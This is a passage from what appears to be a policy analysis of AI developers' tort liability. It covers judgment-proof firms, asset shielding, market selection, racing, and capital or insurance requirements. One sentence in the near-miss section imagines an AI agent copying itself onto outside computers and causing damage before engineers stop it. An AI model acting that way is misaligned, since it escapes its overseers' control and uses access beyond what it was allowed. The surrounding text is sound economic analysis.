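Deterrence depends on how much the owners would lose, even if none of it reached the victims. Shareholders in a $1.5 trillion company have $1.5 trillion to lose. In Shavell's model, that is enough to make them want the ideal level of care against a $1 trillion catastrophe. Against a $10 trillion catastrophe, they would want to spend about $3.4 billion on care instead of the ideal $5.3 billion, leaving the risk at nearly seven times the ideal level. This is much better than the result for a company with only $200 billion at stake.

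However, tort law provides only part of this deterrence. If lost customers and new regulation would destroy $1.2 trillion of the company's value anyway, liability puts only the remaining $300 billion at risk. Market value can also fall for ordinary commercial reasons, which reduces the owners' incentive.

The people who decide on safety may also have less to lose than the shareholders as a group. Anthropic's founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters through a special share with no economic rights. They also own ordinary shares, but their voting power does not depend on how many. However, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects. This could lead it to take more care than its shareholders' losses would justify.

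### Start-ups, subsidiaries, open models and foreign firms

Most AI companies are much poorer than these. A start-up with $20 million in funding is judgment-proof for a $1 billion harm. Its founders may hope to be worth billions, but they already know the company may fail, so a small added chance of bankruptcy from a lawsuit changes their prospects less than it would an established firm's.

Victims may be unable to collect from a developer's rich parent company, such as SpaceX, which owns xAI, or Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. Limited liability protects a parent company as it does any other shareholder, so a plaintiff who sues the subsidiary can ordinarily reach only the subsidiary's assets. To reach the parent's assets, the plaintiff must show that the parent itself committed a tort, or persuade the court to "pierce the corporate veil", which means ignoring the legal separation between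 the two companies. Whom a plaintiff can sue depends largely on which company trained, released or sold the model. Google sells access to its Gemini models itself, so a plaintiff could sue Google directly.

PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, describes Anthropic as a single corporate entity and OpenAI as an arrangement of several. A plaintiff suing a group of companies has to establish which of them was responsible and which holds the money.

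Developers of open-weight models publish the numerical parameters that make a model work, so anyone can run or modify it. Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold such a developer liable even for harm done with a modified version. Meta, which has released models this way, could pay a large award, while a small research group could pay almost nothing. But neither can recall the copies or shut down a dangerous use after release, so liability has to work mainly by influencing the decision to publish.

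A rich foreign developer may still be judgment-proof in an American court. Suppose it has $50 billion at home and $100 million in the United States. If it harms Americans and its home courts refuse to enforce the American judgment, the victims can collect only the $100 million. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's liability judgments, and warns that strict liability rules in one country could drive developers to another.

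### How firms put assets out of reach

A firm can also make itself judgment-proof. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) gives the example of taxis in New York City, where taxi and hired-car accidents rose by 41 percent in the 1990s and many victims could not collect the damages they won. A blind pencil seller collected only $10,000 of a million-dollar award, according to an earlier draft of the paper (Che and Spier, 2005). Most taxis had minimal insurance. An owner's main asset was the medallion, a city licence worth about $275,000, and owners often borrowed so much against it that little was left for victims to seize. Owners of large fleets also divided them among companies that held two or three medallions each.

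An AI company could similarly have one subsidiary run a risky agent while another held the cash and the rights to the models. Courts can pierce the corporate veil and hold owners liable for a company's debts, but they do not do so merely because the company has too little money to pay them. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York court refused to make the owner of several taxi companies pay on that ground alone.

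Economists disagree about how often large firms move risky work to smaller ones to protect their assets. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) attributed a 20 percent increase in the number of small US corporations between 1967 and 1980 to large firms shifting hazardous activities to small ones. Brooks (2002) found the opposite in the oil industry, where companies facing greater liability brought more of their operations in-house. Brooks argued that they may have done so because new rules called for more care.

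Borrowing against assets gives the lender first claim on them, ahead of accident victims. If a firm leases its computer chips, victims can't claim them at all, because they belong to the lessor. In June 2026, investment firms were reportedly arranging about $36 billion of debt for a separate company that would buy chips designed by Google and lease them to Anthropic, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which did not confirm that the deal had closed. A fast-growing company has good commercial reasons to lease chips, and nothing suggests that Anthropic wanted to avoid paying victims, but victims would still be unable to seize the leased chips. Anthropic has also begun to buy some of its own equipment, Tully reports. Its creditors could seize that equipment unless Anthropic pledges it to lenders.

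A firm can also sell its future income, through securitisation. A separate company pays cash now for the right to collect the firm's revenue later, such as fees from equipment leases. If the firm goes bankrupt, this revenue is outside its estate. An AI developer could in principle sell several years of subscription income this way.

The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki argued in *The Death of Liability* (1996) that such arrangements would destroy the liability system. LoPucki wrote that the "system by which money judgments are enforced is beginning to fail" and blamed legal structures that let potential defendants keep their assets away from creditors. On this view, even a rich firm could escape liability if it planned ahead.

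Steven Schwarcz replied in 1999 that securitisation only exchanges one asset for another. A developer that sells $10 billion of future subscriptions for $10 billion in cash has not reduced what victims can collect, because they can take the cash. James J. White, another legal scholar, argued in 1998 that public companies' accounts showed none of the general move towards secured debt that LoPucki's thesis implied.

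Che and Spier reply to Schwarcz that the owners can take the cash out. The company can pay dividends, buy back shares or raise salaries, and limited liability then protects the money in shareholders' hands. Courts can sometimes reverse these payments under fraudulent transfer law, for example if the company was insolvent or kept unreasonably little capital. But they can usually reverse only payments made in the last few years, and a court might not count a remote catastrophe when deciding how much capital was reasonable.

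Frontier developers are currently raising enormous amounts of cash and keeping it, which is the reverse of what LoPucki feared. They need the money for computing, and their suppliers want customers who can pay. They could keep less of it if the industry matures and begins to return money to shareholders.

### Che and Spier's model

Che and Spier analyse how an owner who wanted to keep money from victims would borrow. In their example, a taxi owner needs $300 to buy a medallion, which keeps its value, and will earn $200 in fares. There is a one-in-ten chance of an accident that does $1,000 of harm. The medallion and fares together are worth only $500, so the business could not pay for all of the harm.

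If the $300 loan is secured on the medallion, the lender is always repaid, so it charges no interest. After an accident, the lender takes the medallion and the victim takes the $200. If the lender is instead repaid only after the victim, it loses everything in an accident and must charge about 11 percent interest to break even. The owner then keeps only $167 in a year without an accident, compared with $200 under the secured loan. On average, the secured loan makes the owner $30 better off, entirely at the victim's expense.

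The loan also affects how much care the owner takes. Suppose the chance of an accident is 20 percent, and the owner can halve it with effort that costs the equivalent of $18. The effort is worthwhile because it prevents $100 of expected harm. With the secured loan, the owner has $200 to lose, so reducing the risk by ten percentage points is worth $20 and the owner makes the effort. With the loan that ranks behind the victim, the same reduction is worth at most $16.70 to the owner, who therefore doesn't make the effort.

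If the size of the loan is fixed, securing it leads the owner to take more care, even though the victim receives less after an accident. But the owner also chooses how much to borrow, and an owner who borrows another $200 against the fares and spends it has nothing left to lose.

| How the owner borrows | Owner's loss in an accident | Victim receives | Does the owner take care? |
|---|---|---|---|
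| $300, secured | $200 | $200 | Yes |
| $300, ranking behind the victim | At most $167 | $500 | No |
| $500, secured | Nothing | Nothing | No |

Che and Spier therefore reject always paying victims before lenders. This would stop the owner borrowing the extra $200, but it would also raise the interest on the loan, which would lead the owner to take less care. They find that making lenders liable for the unpaid harm would reduce care further. They propose a "Limited Seniority Rule", under which secured lenders are paid before victims only up to a set amount. In the example, a limit of $300 lets the owner borrow cheaply to buy the medallion and removes any advantage from borrowing more.

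Setting that limit would be harder for an AI developer, because its need for chips can multiply within a year, whereas a medallion has a known price. A regulator would struggle to tell necessary borrowing from borrowing meant to strip the company of assets. In the model, the person who chooses the level of care also owns everything left after the lender is paid. Founders who have sold most of their company to investors would bear only part of the loss if damages consumed that remainder, and Che and Spier find that selling shares to outsiders gives worse incentives to take care than secured debt does.

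### Pollution after the Bestfoods ruling

The Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998) made it possible to measure what happens when a parent company becomes better protected from its subsidiaries' debts. The case concerned the federal Superfund law, which makes companies pay to clean up hazardous waste. Lower courts had disagreed about when a parent had to pay for a subsidiary's site, and some had held parents liable if they exercised control over the subsidiary. The Supreme Court held that control of the subsidiary was not enough. The government had to show either that the parent had itself run the polluting facility or that there were grounds for piercing the corporate veil.

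The ruling strengthened protection for parent companies in some parts of the country and changed little in others, where courts already applied a similar rule. Pat Akey and Ian Appel, in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), used this difference to study the toxic emissions that industrial plants reported to the Environmental Protection Agency. They compared changes in emissions at subsidiaries whose parents gained protection with changes at subsidiaries whose parents did not. A nationwide trend would affect both groups, so it would not explain a gap between them.

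Emissions rose by 5 to 9 percent at the subsidiaries whose parents had gained protection, relative to the others. Akey and Appel found that the plants had invested less in technology to reduce pollution, and the evidence did not point to higher production as the cause. Care therefore fell while the activity level stayed about the same. Akey and Appel link differences in the effect between firms to the risk of insolvency and to executives' pay.

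This is good evidence that firms respond to how much they stand to lose, because a court made the change, not the firms themselves. It is weaker evidence of how strongly AI firms would respond. The subsidiaries remained liable for cleaning up their own sites, and pollution regulations stayed in force, so the ruling removed only part of the pressure to be careful. Managers can also estimate the cost of toxic waste from experience. A parent that puts a frontier developer in a separate subsidiary protects itself against a much larger and rarer loss, which its managers may never have planned for.

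## Which developers survive when the worst penalty is bankruptcy

Liability could make the industry safer through selection, even if no manager thinks about a catastrophe, as careful developers take customers from careless ones. How well this works depends on how often careless developers have to pay damages and how much faster they grow before they do.

### Survival without foresight

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that economists can predict which firms will prosper without assuming that anyone runs them well. Profitable firms survive and loss-making firms disappear, whatever their managers intended. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might wrongly think they had chosen it for the petrol.

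The same reasoning applies when costs change. If wages rise, firms that already use less labour have lower costs and grow at the expense of the others, even if no manager reduces the workforce. Damages can put careless firms at a similar disadvantage, as they did the pump company that skipped its gauge test. Milton Friedman made a similar argument in 1953 to defend the assumption that firms maximise profits. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) quotes his claim that a business that happens to behave like a profit maximiser "will prosper and acquire resources with which to expand".

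The usual objection is that competition favours whatever is profitable over the period in question, and safety against rare events may not be. A developer that skips tests saves money every year, and unless a catastrophe happens, its accounts look like those of an efficient firm. Alchian accepted that the winners need only be better than their actual competitors, and that greater uncertainty makes profits more likely to go to the "venturesome and lucky" than to the careful.

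Long survival is therefore weak evidence of care. Suppose a careful developer has a 0.1 percent chance of ruin each year and a reckless one has a 1 percent chance. After ten years, about 99 percent of the careful developers and 90 percent of the reckless ones would still be in business. If someone first thought a developer equally likely to be careful or reckless, ten years without a disaster should lower their estimate of the chance that it is reckless only from 50 to 48 percent. Alchian also expected firms to copy whatever successful firms have in common. If the fastest-growing developers test less, their rivals may conclude that testing less is good practice.

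Later economists found that the selection argument holds only under certain conditions. *Market Competition and Selection*, a survey by Blume and Easley (2007), describes a model with fixed prices and the same technology for every firm, in which profit maximisers come to dominate. If prices change as some firms outgrow others, inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. Investors with accurate beliefs tend to prevail if they can trade claims on every possible event and are as patient as everyone else, but may not if some of those claims can't be traded. An investor who correctly estimates a 1 percent risk of an AI catastrophe, and bets on it against someone who estimates 0.1 percent, loses a little money every year that no catastrophe occurs.

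### A model with two kinds of developer

A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how weakly bankruptcy can filter out reckless developers. Careful developers never go bankrupt and stay the same size, measured by the money and computing power they can use to expand. Reckless developers grow 5 percent a year because they release AI models sooner and spend less on testing, but each has a 1 percent chance a year of causing a catastrophe that bankrupts it.

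If reckless developers start the year with $100 billion in total, they end it with about $104 billion on average, even after bankruptcies. Their size relative to careful developers therefore grows by about 4 percent a year. If the two groups start out equal in size, these averages imply that the reckless group makes up about 60 percent of the industry after ten years, compared with 62 percent if there were no liability.

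The reckless group's relative growth is very close to its growth advantage minus its yearly chance of ruin. Liability shrinks the group's share only if the chance of ruin exceeds the growth advantage, which here is nearly 5 percent a year. A developer with that chance of ruin would have about a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within a decade. Reckless developers with a lower chance would still gain ground on careful ones.

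Careful developers would outgrow reckless ones if developers paid for all the harm they risked. Suppose a reckless developer has $100 billion and a 1 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, or 10 percent of the developer's size. Paying that amount every year would make it shrink by about 5 percent a year relative to its careful rivals. Bankruptcy limits its average loss to $1 billion a year, which is too little to offset its faster growth.

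These averages also don't show how rarely the filter would operate in an industry with few firms. With five reckless developers, there is about a 60 percent chance that none of them fails in ten years. In that case, liability for catastrophes removes none of them, and they gain the full 5 percent a year.

Over a much longer period, cautious firms are more likely to survive. Dutta and Radner showed that a firm that maximises the value of payments to its owners is certain to fail eventually. Such a firm accumulates capital up to a certain level and pays out the rest, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. A firm that pays out less than it earns can keep building reserves and may survive forever. If new firms behave in sufficiently varied ways, almost all of those that survive for a long time will be firms that did not maximise profits.

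In the two-type model, any fixed group of reckless developers also eventually dies out. The group's average size keeps growing only because a few lucky survivors become enormous. But with five such developers, competition would remove them all only after five catastrophes, which would take about 230 years on average. The chance of all five failing within 50 years is about 1 percent.

The 5-point growth advantage is an assumption, and nobody knows the true figure for AI. If customers pay more for reliable models, careful developers might grow faster than reckless ones even without liability. Customers are more likely to pay for fewer everyday mistakes, which they notice, than for a model that won't help someone build a biological weapon, which most of them will never test.

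### Penalties for near misses

A filter works better when it operates often. A near miss is an event that causes harm the developer can pay for but shows that a catastrophe could have happened. For example, an agent might copy itself onto outside computers and do $1 million of damage before engineers stop it. Suppose each reckless developer has a 20 percent chance of a near miss each year and careful developers have none. If there are five reckless developers, at least one will almost certainly have a near miss within ten years.

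Penalties for near misses would have to be very large. Over five years, a reckless developer that avoids bankruptcy gains about 28 percent in size relative to a careful one. It can expect one near miss in that time, so the penalty must take about 22 percent of the developer's size to cancel the gain. Allowing for the chance of ruin lowers the figure to slightly under 20 percent. For a developer with $200 billion, a 22 percent penalty would be more than $40 billion.

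That is about two-thirds of what Deepwater Horizon cost BP. A court would have to award it for a near miss that did perhaps $1 million of damage, and could do so only through punitive damages. Careful developers may also have near misses. If they had them in 5 percent of years, the penalty would need to exceed a quarter of the firm's size, because it would sometimes fall on the firms it is supposed to help.

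### When bankruptcy does not clear out careless firms

In the model, a catastrophe ruins only the developer that caused it. In practice, customers might abandon every company's AI agents, or governments might shut down the whole industry. If a catastrophe ruined careful and reckless developers alike, it would leave their relative sizes unchanged, and the reckless ones would keep their full growth advantage.

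Selection also works only if some competitors survive. In Alchian's example, the travellers who run out of petrol stop while the others carry on. If a catastrophe killed everyone, no careful developers would be left to expand, and they would have no customers to serve.

Delayed harm also weakens the filter, because the firm may no longer exist when the harm appears. Mason and Swanson (1996), in *Long-term Liability and the Choice of Liquidation*, modelled owners who take early profits and close the firm before victims can claim. State law generally allows claims against former shareholders for a fixed period after a company dissolves, commonly three to five years, according to Hansmann and Kraakman. Someone might use a published AI model to cause harm long after that period ends.

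Simulations by Mason and Swanson suggest that this strategy is most tempting when extra capital adds little output, much of the original investment is unrecoverable, and spending on care does little to reduce the risk. Frontier AI developers cannot recover the money they spend on training a model, and spending on care may do little to reduce their risk. But the first condition does not currently hold, because developers still expect high returns from more computing power, so their owners have a strong reason to keep the business going.

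New firms can also replace the ones that fail. Engineers from a bankrupt developer can start another company, and a start-up has little to lose. If a new reckless developer of the same size replaced each one that failed, the reckless group would still grow by the full 5 percent a year. Requirements that firms must meet before operating can keep such entrants out, much as some small oil producers left the industry when Texas required them to post bonds.

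### Small firms in hazardous industries

Greater liability may even increase the number of firms that cannot pay. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this effect in industries where workers were exposed to hazards that could cause disease many years later. The eventual claims are large enough to give a large company a reason to avoid them, and the delay gives it time to hand the dangerous work to a small firm.

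*Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) gives the example of Allied Chemical, which in 1973 contracted out production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small firm owned by two former Allied employees. Kepone dust covered the plant's floor, and its fumes sometimes stopped traffic nearby. The Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the firm was worth $32 by then and never paid.

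Ringleb and Wiggins attributed a 20 percent increase in small corporations to liability, based on regressions on small firms' entry into the American economy between 1967 and 1980. Liability rules changed in the early 1970s, during that period. The rate of small-firm formation rose noticeably in hazardous industries compared with the general trend.

The estimated effect is large but hard to interpret because, as Hansmann and Kraakman point out, the study does not report how many of the small firms were subsidiaries of larger ones. A company that moves a dangerous plant into a subsidiary may keep the same managers and equipment and change only how much victims can collect. An independent firm may also be less competent, as Life Sciences seems to have been.

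Alberini and Austin studied how strict liability for cleaning up hazardous waste sites affected toxic spills from 1987 to 1995. The number of states with strict liability rose from 27 to 40 over that period, so they could compare spills between states and over time. States with more serious spills were more likely to adopt strict liability, so a simple comparison would be misleading. After accounting for this, they found that strict liability made spills less severe. They also found signs that risky work was moving to small firms, a tendency they considered widespread.

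A later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* concludes more cautiously that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but that their number did not necessarily grow in response to liability. This weakens the case for a general 20 percent effect, but is less reassuring about safety, because the same number of small firms can do more damage if they take on more dangerous work.

*Liability and Organizational Choice* (Brooks 2002) documents the clearest counterexample, the oil industry's move to bring shipping in-house. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska in 1989, many states passed laws that allowed unlimited liability for spills. The major oil companies then carried more of their own crude, both in total and as a share, although observers had predicted that responsible shipping companies would leave American waters to poorly funded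 operators.

Brooks explains this with a model in which a large firm can either do a risky job itself or hire a contractor with assets of 500. An accident would cause 1,000 of harm. If the large firm does the job carefully, its expected profit is 79. If it hires the contractor, the two firms' combined expected profit is 86, because the contractor spends less on care and cannot pay for all the harm. But a court may make the large firm pay the shortfall. If the chance of this exceeds 70 percent, the large firm expects more profit from doing the job itself. When the harm doubles to 2,000, the threshold falls to about 57 percent.

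Greater liability therefore pushes dangerous work towards poor firms mainly where courts rarely hold the companies that hire those firms responsible. In AI, this is more likely to happen with using models than with training them. Few small firms can afford to train a frontier model, but many can build a risky agent on an open-weight one, and a large company could hire them to run it.

### Racing between developers

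Competition can also make careful developers reckless. Ben Gil Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, argues that a race between developers compounds the judgment-proof problem. The first company to sell a highly capable general-purpose model may win a disproportionate share of the market and raise money more easily. A company that moves computing power and staff from improving its models to safety risks not being first. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, said he gave up an earlier reluctance to work on AI and humanoid robots after concluding that others would build them anyway and that he could "either be a spectator or a participant".

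Suppose two developers compete for a market worth $500 billion to the winner. If both are careful, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. A developer that cuts corners while its rival stays careful raises its chance to 60 percent, which is worth $50 billion. Cutting corners also adds one percentage point to its risk of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. If it has only $100 billion to lose, the damages it expects to pay rise by $1 billion, so it cuts corners. Its rival has the same incentive. When both cut corners, each again has a 50 percent chance of winning, but a catastrophe is more likely.

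This problem would remain even if the developers could pay in full. Cutting corners would then raise expected damages by $10 billion instead of $1 billion, still far less than the $50 billion gain. That gain comes entirely at the rival's expense, so society gets nothing in return for the extra risk. A court would need to award more than $5 trillion, five times the harm, to deter corner-cutting through damages alone. Weil accepts that winner-take-all races may cause distortions beyond the risks developers impose on others.

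The result depends on how much a developer gains by cutting corners. A few months' lead may be worth much less if several companies can share the market. Suppose cutting corners raised a developer's chance of winning by only one percentage point, and that this gain was worth $5 billion. A developer that could pay for the whole catastrophe would then stay careful, but one that could pay only $100 billion would not. Solving the judgment-proof problem could therefore be enough to keep developers careful in a mild race, but not in an intense one.

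A reckless release may help a developer outlast its rivals even if the release loses money. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* shows that when firms have market power, one that sacrifices some of its own profit can outlast its competitors if it hurts them more. A developer might lose $1 billion by giving away a poorly tested model, but still improve its chances of outlasting its careful rivals if the release costs each of them $2 billion.

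## Requiring capital or insurance before a firm may operate

A financial responsibility requirement obliges a firm to hold a set amount of assets, insurance or both before it may operate. It takes effect before anyone suffers harm, which helps when the firm might be gone by the time a court ordered it to pay. The Hamilton Project (2023) points out that in natural gas drilling, for example, revenue arrives at once, while the damage may become clear only after the producer has closed. American operators of landfills, underground fuel tanks, offshore rigs and oil tankers must show that they have enough capital, according to Boyd's *Banking on "Green Money"*. Most states also require drivers to carry insurance.

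Lawmakers may require capital or insurance mainly to ensure that victims get paid. In 2005 Shavell examined whether these requirements also make firms behave better. He found that this depends on whether firms meet them with their own money or with insurance, and on how well insurers can observe the care firms take.

### A minimum amount of assets

The simplest rule bars any firm that owns less than a set amount from operating. Shavell assumes that the state can see what each firm owns, but not how careful it is or how much it gains from the activity. He also assumes that each firm's assets are fixed and that a firm is strictly liable for any harm it causes.

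A minimum capital requirement works only by keeping out poorer firms, which have the least reason to take care or to hold back a harmful model. It does not change how much care qualifying firms take, because a developer with $400 billion has the same amount to lose whether the minimum is zero or $300 billion.

A minimum capital requirement keeps out some firms that ought to operate. In the trillion-dollar example, a developer with $200 billion spends $1.39 billion on care and leaves a 0.5 percent risk of catastrophe, so care and expected harm together cost society $6.39 billion. If its model is worth $8 billion, society is better off with the release, even at this level of care, but a $300 billion minimum would prevent it.

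Shavell proved that a minimum asset requirement is worth having only if the average gain from the activity is smaller than the expected harm when nobody takes care. In the trillion-dollar example, that expected harm is $20 billion. If the models that developers might release were worth more than this on average, the state should let every developer operate, whatever its assets.

Shavell also proved that the best minimum is always below the full harm. Suppose the minimum equals the full harm of $1 trillion, and the state lowers it slightly. The firms that can now enter are able to pay for almost all the harm, so they take nearly ideal care and release hardly any models that they shouldn't. Society gains the value of their good releases and loses almost nothing from the bad ones.

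How far below the harm the minimum should be depends on what the models are worth. Suppose their values follow an exponential distribution, in which low values are common and high ones rare, with an average of m billion dollars. A developer whose assets, y billion dollars, are exactly at the minimum spends x billion on care and expects to pay $1 billion in damages. It releases any model worth more than x + 1, and with this distribution the models it releases are worth x + 1 + m on average. They cost society x + 1,000/y. The best minimum makes these two amounts equal:

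y = 1,000/(1 + m)

The best minimum is $200 billion, a fifth of the harm, if the average model is worth $4 billion. That minimum falls to $100 billion if the average model is worth $9 billion, because society loses more when a developer is excluded. A legislature would therefore need estimates of both the benefits of AI models and the harm they might do.

### Compulsory insurance when the insurer can see care

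Most of the statutes Shavell examined let a firm combine assets and insurance to reach the required amount. An uninsured person with $100,000 who has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm expects to lose only $1,000. If the law requires them to buy $500,000 of cover, a fair premium is $5,000. This much higher cost makes them less likely to take part in the activity for a small gain.

The premium can also encourage care. Reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves an uninsured person with $100,000 only $100 on average, but if the insurer can see the improvement, it lowers the premium on $500,000 of cover by $500.

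Suppose a legislature requires $300 billion in capital or insurance in the trillion-dollar example. The developer with $100 billion buys about $201 billion of coverage, which fills the gap and replaces the money it spends on the premium. Through the premium and its remaining assets, it now bears the expected cost of a $300 billion loss, so it takes as much care as a firm that owns $300 billion. Its spending on care rises from about $0.69 billion to $1.8 billion, and the risk falls from 1 percent to about 0.33 percent.

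The premium would be only about $0.67 billion, because the insurer expects a 1-in-300 chance of paying out. This assumes that insurers charge exactly their expected claims and have no running costs. It also assumes that an insurer would sell a policy this large, which is uncertain.

Shavell found that the best insurance requirement always does more good than the best minimum-asset rule when insurers can observe how much care a firm takes. His proof replaces the best minimum-asset rule with an insurance requirement whose premium equals the minimum. The same firms stay out, because they cannot afford the premium. But firms with modest assets that could have entered under the asset rule must now buy insurance, so they take more care and give up some harmful activities.

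Requiring insurance also allows more firms to operate than requiring capital does, if full cover costs less than the best minimum capital requirement. In the example, the best minimum is $200 billion when the average model is worth $4 billion, while full cover for a firm that takes ideal care costs at most about $1 billion. A developer with a little over $4 billion could pay for both the care and the premium, and would then behave as if it could pay for the whole catastrophe.

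Jost (1996) found that requiring full cover is best when insurers can observe care, as Shavell recounts. That paper and Polborn (1998) are part of an earlier literature which found that compulsory insurance can improve decisions about whether to take part in an activity, and can increase care if insurers observe it. That literature did not compare insurance with a minimum-asset rule, or allow for people who would gain more from the activity than the expected harm but could not afford the premium. Shavell allowed for such people and found that the best requirement could be less than full cover.

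This exception matters less for a company, because it can borrow against its expected profits to pay the premium. If a model is worth releasing mainly because of what it will earn, investors have reason to lend the money. A non-profit that gives away its model would find it harder to pay, because the model might save its users billions of dollars without earning the non-profit anything.

### When the insurer cannot see care

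If an insurer cannot see how careful a firm is, it has to base the premium on how careful it expects the firm to be. Taking more care then doesn't lower the firm's premium, and being insured can make the firm less careful.

Insurance can create moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else bears the loss. In Shavell's example, a person with $200,000 who might owe $100,000 stands to lose the full $100,000 without insurance, but only $20,000 with $80,000 of cover.

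Requiring partial insurance can make a judgment-proof firm less careful, because the premium reduces what the firm has left to lose. If someone with $200,000 might cause $1 million of harm, $500,000 of cover would not save them from ruin. But a $30,000 premium would leave them with only $170,000 to lose, so they would take less care. Pitchford (1995) found that interest payments have the same effect.

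In the trillion-dollar example, the developer with $100 billion would pay about $2.06 billion for the same cover if the insurer could not see how much care it took. Its spending on care would fall slightly, from $693 million to $672 million, and the risk would rise from 1 percent to 1.02 percent. Compulsory insurance would not make this developer safer, but it would give victims far more money. The table compares the outcomes for this developer. The developer's own expected cost includes care, the premium and the expected loss of its remaining assets.

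| Requirement | Can the insurer see care? | Care | Risk | Developer's expected cost | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $0.69 billion | 1% | $1.69 billion | $10.69 billion |
| $300 billion | Yes | $1.79 billion | 0.33% | $2.79 billion | $5.13 billion |
| $300 billion | No | $0.67 billion | 1.02% | $3.74 billion | $10.88 billion |
| $1 trillion | Yes | $3.0 billion | 0.1% | $4.0 billion | $4.0 billion |
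| $1 trillion | No | $0.59 billion | 1.11% | $11.71 billion | $11.71 billion |

Insurance discourages some bad releases even when the insurer cannot observe how much care the developer takes. In the earlier example, a developer facing no requirement would release a model worth $2 billion. Under a $300 billion requirement, the release would cost it $3.74 billion, so it would not release the model. But it would still release a model worth $5 billion, and society would lose almost $6 billion on average.

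Shavell gives an example in which this effect makes insurance better than a minimum-asset rule. An activity has a one in ten chance of causing $100 of harm, however careful people are, so its expected harm is $10. Two-thirds of people would gain $5 from it and the rest $15, so only those who would gain $15 should take part. The best minimum is $50, because anyone with less expects to pay under $5 in damages and would take part even for a $5 gain. But it also excludes people with less than $50 who would gain $15. Compulsory cover of $100 costs everyone $10, so those who would gain $5 stay out and those who would gain $15 can take part if they can afford the premium.

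A minimum-asset rule can do better when taking care reduces the risk. In Shavell's other example, spending $2.49 on care reduces the chance of $100 of harm from 15 percent to 10 percent. People have either $20 or $50, and would gain either $5 or $13 from the activity. Care lowers expected liability by $2.50 for a person with $50, slightly more than the $2.49 spent, but by only $1 for a person with $20. A minimum of $50 therefore admits only people who will take care.

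No insurance requirement works as well in this case. The required coverage would have to exceed about $87 to deter the careless people who have $20 and would gain $13. The people with $50 would then have to buy insurance too, and the premium would leave them with so little money that taking care would no longer be worth the $2.49 it costs them.

If insurers cannot observe how careful a firm is, compulsory insurance is the better rule when the main problem is that too many firms operate and care does little to reduce the risk. A minimum-asset rule is better when the firms that meet it should operate and paying a premium would make them noticeably less careful. For a rare catastrophe, the premium is a small share of a large developer's assets, so it reduces care only slightly. The greater loss is the extra care that insurance would have encouraged if the insurer could observe what the developer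 was doing.

An insurance requirement can reduce care if a firm may not count its own assets toward it. Suppose a developer has $1.5 trillion, enough to pay for the whole catastrophe. If the law made it buy a $700 billion policy, and the insurer could not observe how careful it was, the developer would have only $300 billion at stake and would cut its spending on care from $3.0 billion to $1.8 billion. Shavell considers prohibiting liability insurance, because a risk-averse firm that cannot buy it may be more careful.

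### Raising capital instead of staying out

Shavell's result that a minimum-asset rule leaves care unchanged depends on each firm's assets being fixed. Pitchford assumed instead that owners could put more money into their firm. In that model, a capital requirement makes them invest more, and the firm then takes more care because it has more to lose. Pitchford therefore found that the best requirement is the largest amount the owners can invest.

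Frontier developers are closer to Pitchford's assumption, as Anthropic's share sale showed. If the developer with $100 billion raised another $200 billion and kept it, it would spend $1.8 billion on care and leave the risk at 0.33 percent. Insurance would have the same effect if the insurer could observe the developer's care, but with the added capital nobody outside the firm would need to observe its testing. Shavell accepts that the best minimum is higher when firms can raise money, because the rule then excludes fewer worthwhile firms.

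In the example, the extra $200 billion reduces the combined cost of care and expected harm by about $5.6 billion, so it is worth holding only if keeping it in reserve for as long as the risk lasts costs less than 2.8 percent of the amount. Developers usually raise money to spend it on computing, which is worth much less to victims than cash. A useful rule would have to make them keep some of the money in assets that hold their value after a disaster, such as government bonds.

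Che and Spier found that selling shares to outsiders weakens the incentive to take care, so Pitchford's result also applies less well when the new money comes from outside shareholders.

A capital requirement would stop owners from withdrawing the required money before victims claim it, but it would also have to stop the firm from pledging that money to lenders. Texas deals with this problem in the oil industry by ranking the state's claim on an insolvent producer's assets ahead of secured debt.

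### Oil producers in Texas

Texas also provides the most detailed evidence on how a financial responsibility requirement changes an industry. A 2001 law required every oil and gas producer to post a bond or similar security, which pays if the producer fails to clean up its wells. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) reports that insurers price the bonds partly on the producer's ability to pay for environmental damage and partly on its safety record.

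Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to study the effects of the bond requirement. Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had already assigned the renewal months, so producers could not choose their deadlines. Boomhower could therefore compare producers that already had bonds with similar ones that did not yet need them.

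Many of the smallest producers left. According to Boomhower's online appendix, 14.9 percent of producers active before 1997 left in the year the rule took effect, compared with 9.2 percent the year before and 5.5 percent the year after. In the smallest fifth, 28.3 percent left, up from 16.5 percent the year before, while in the largest fifth 7.1 percent left, almost the same as the year before.

Their wells often passed to other companies. In the year the rule took effect, 15.6 percent of the leases held by the smallest three-fifths of producers changed hands, compared with 9 percent in the years around it. The small producers that stayed produced about 5 percent less. Most of the lost output moved to larger companies with better environmental records, but some high-cost production stopped. Boomhower argues that this production may have done more harm than good.

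Producers that left also abandoned fewer wells without plugging them, about three a month after the rule compared with about 16 before. Boomhower estimates that each abandoned well does about $120,000 of damage, mainly because it may contaminate groundwater. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 23 percent.

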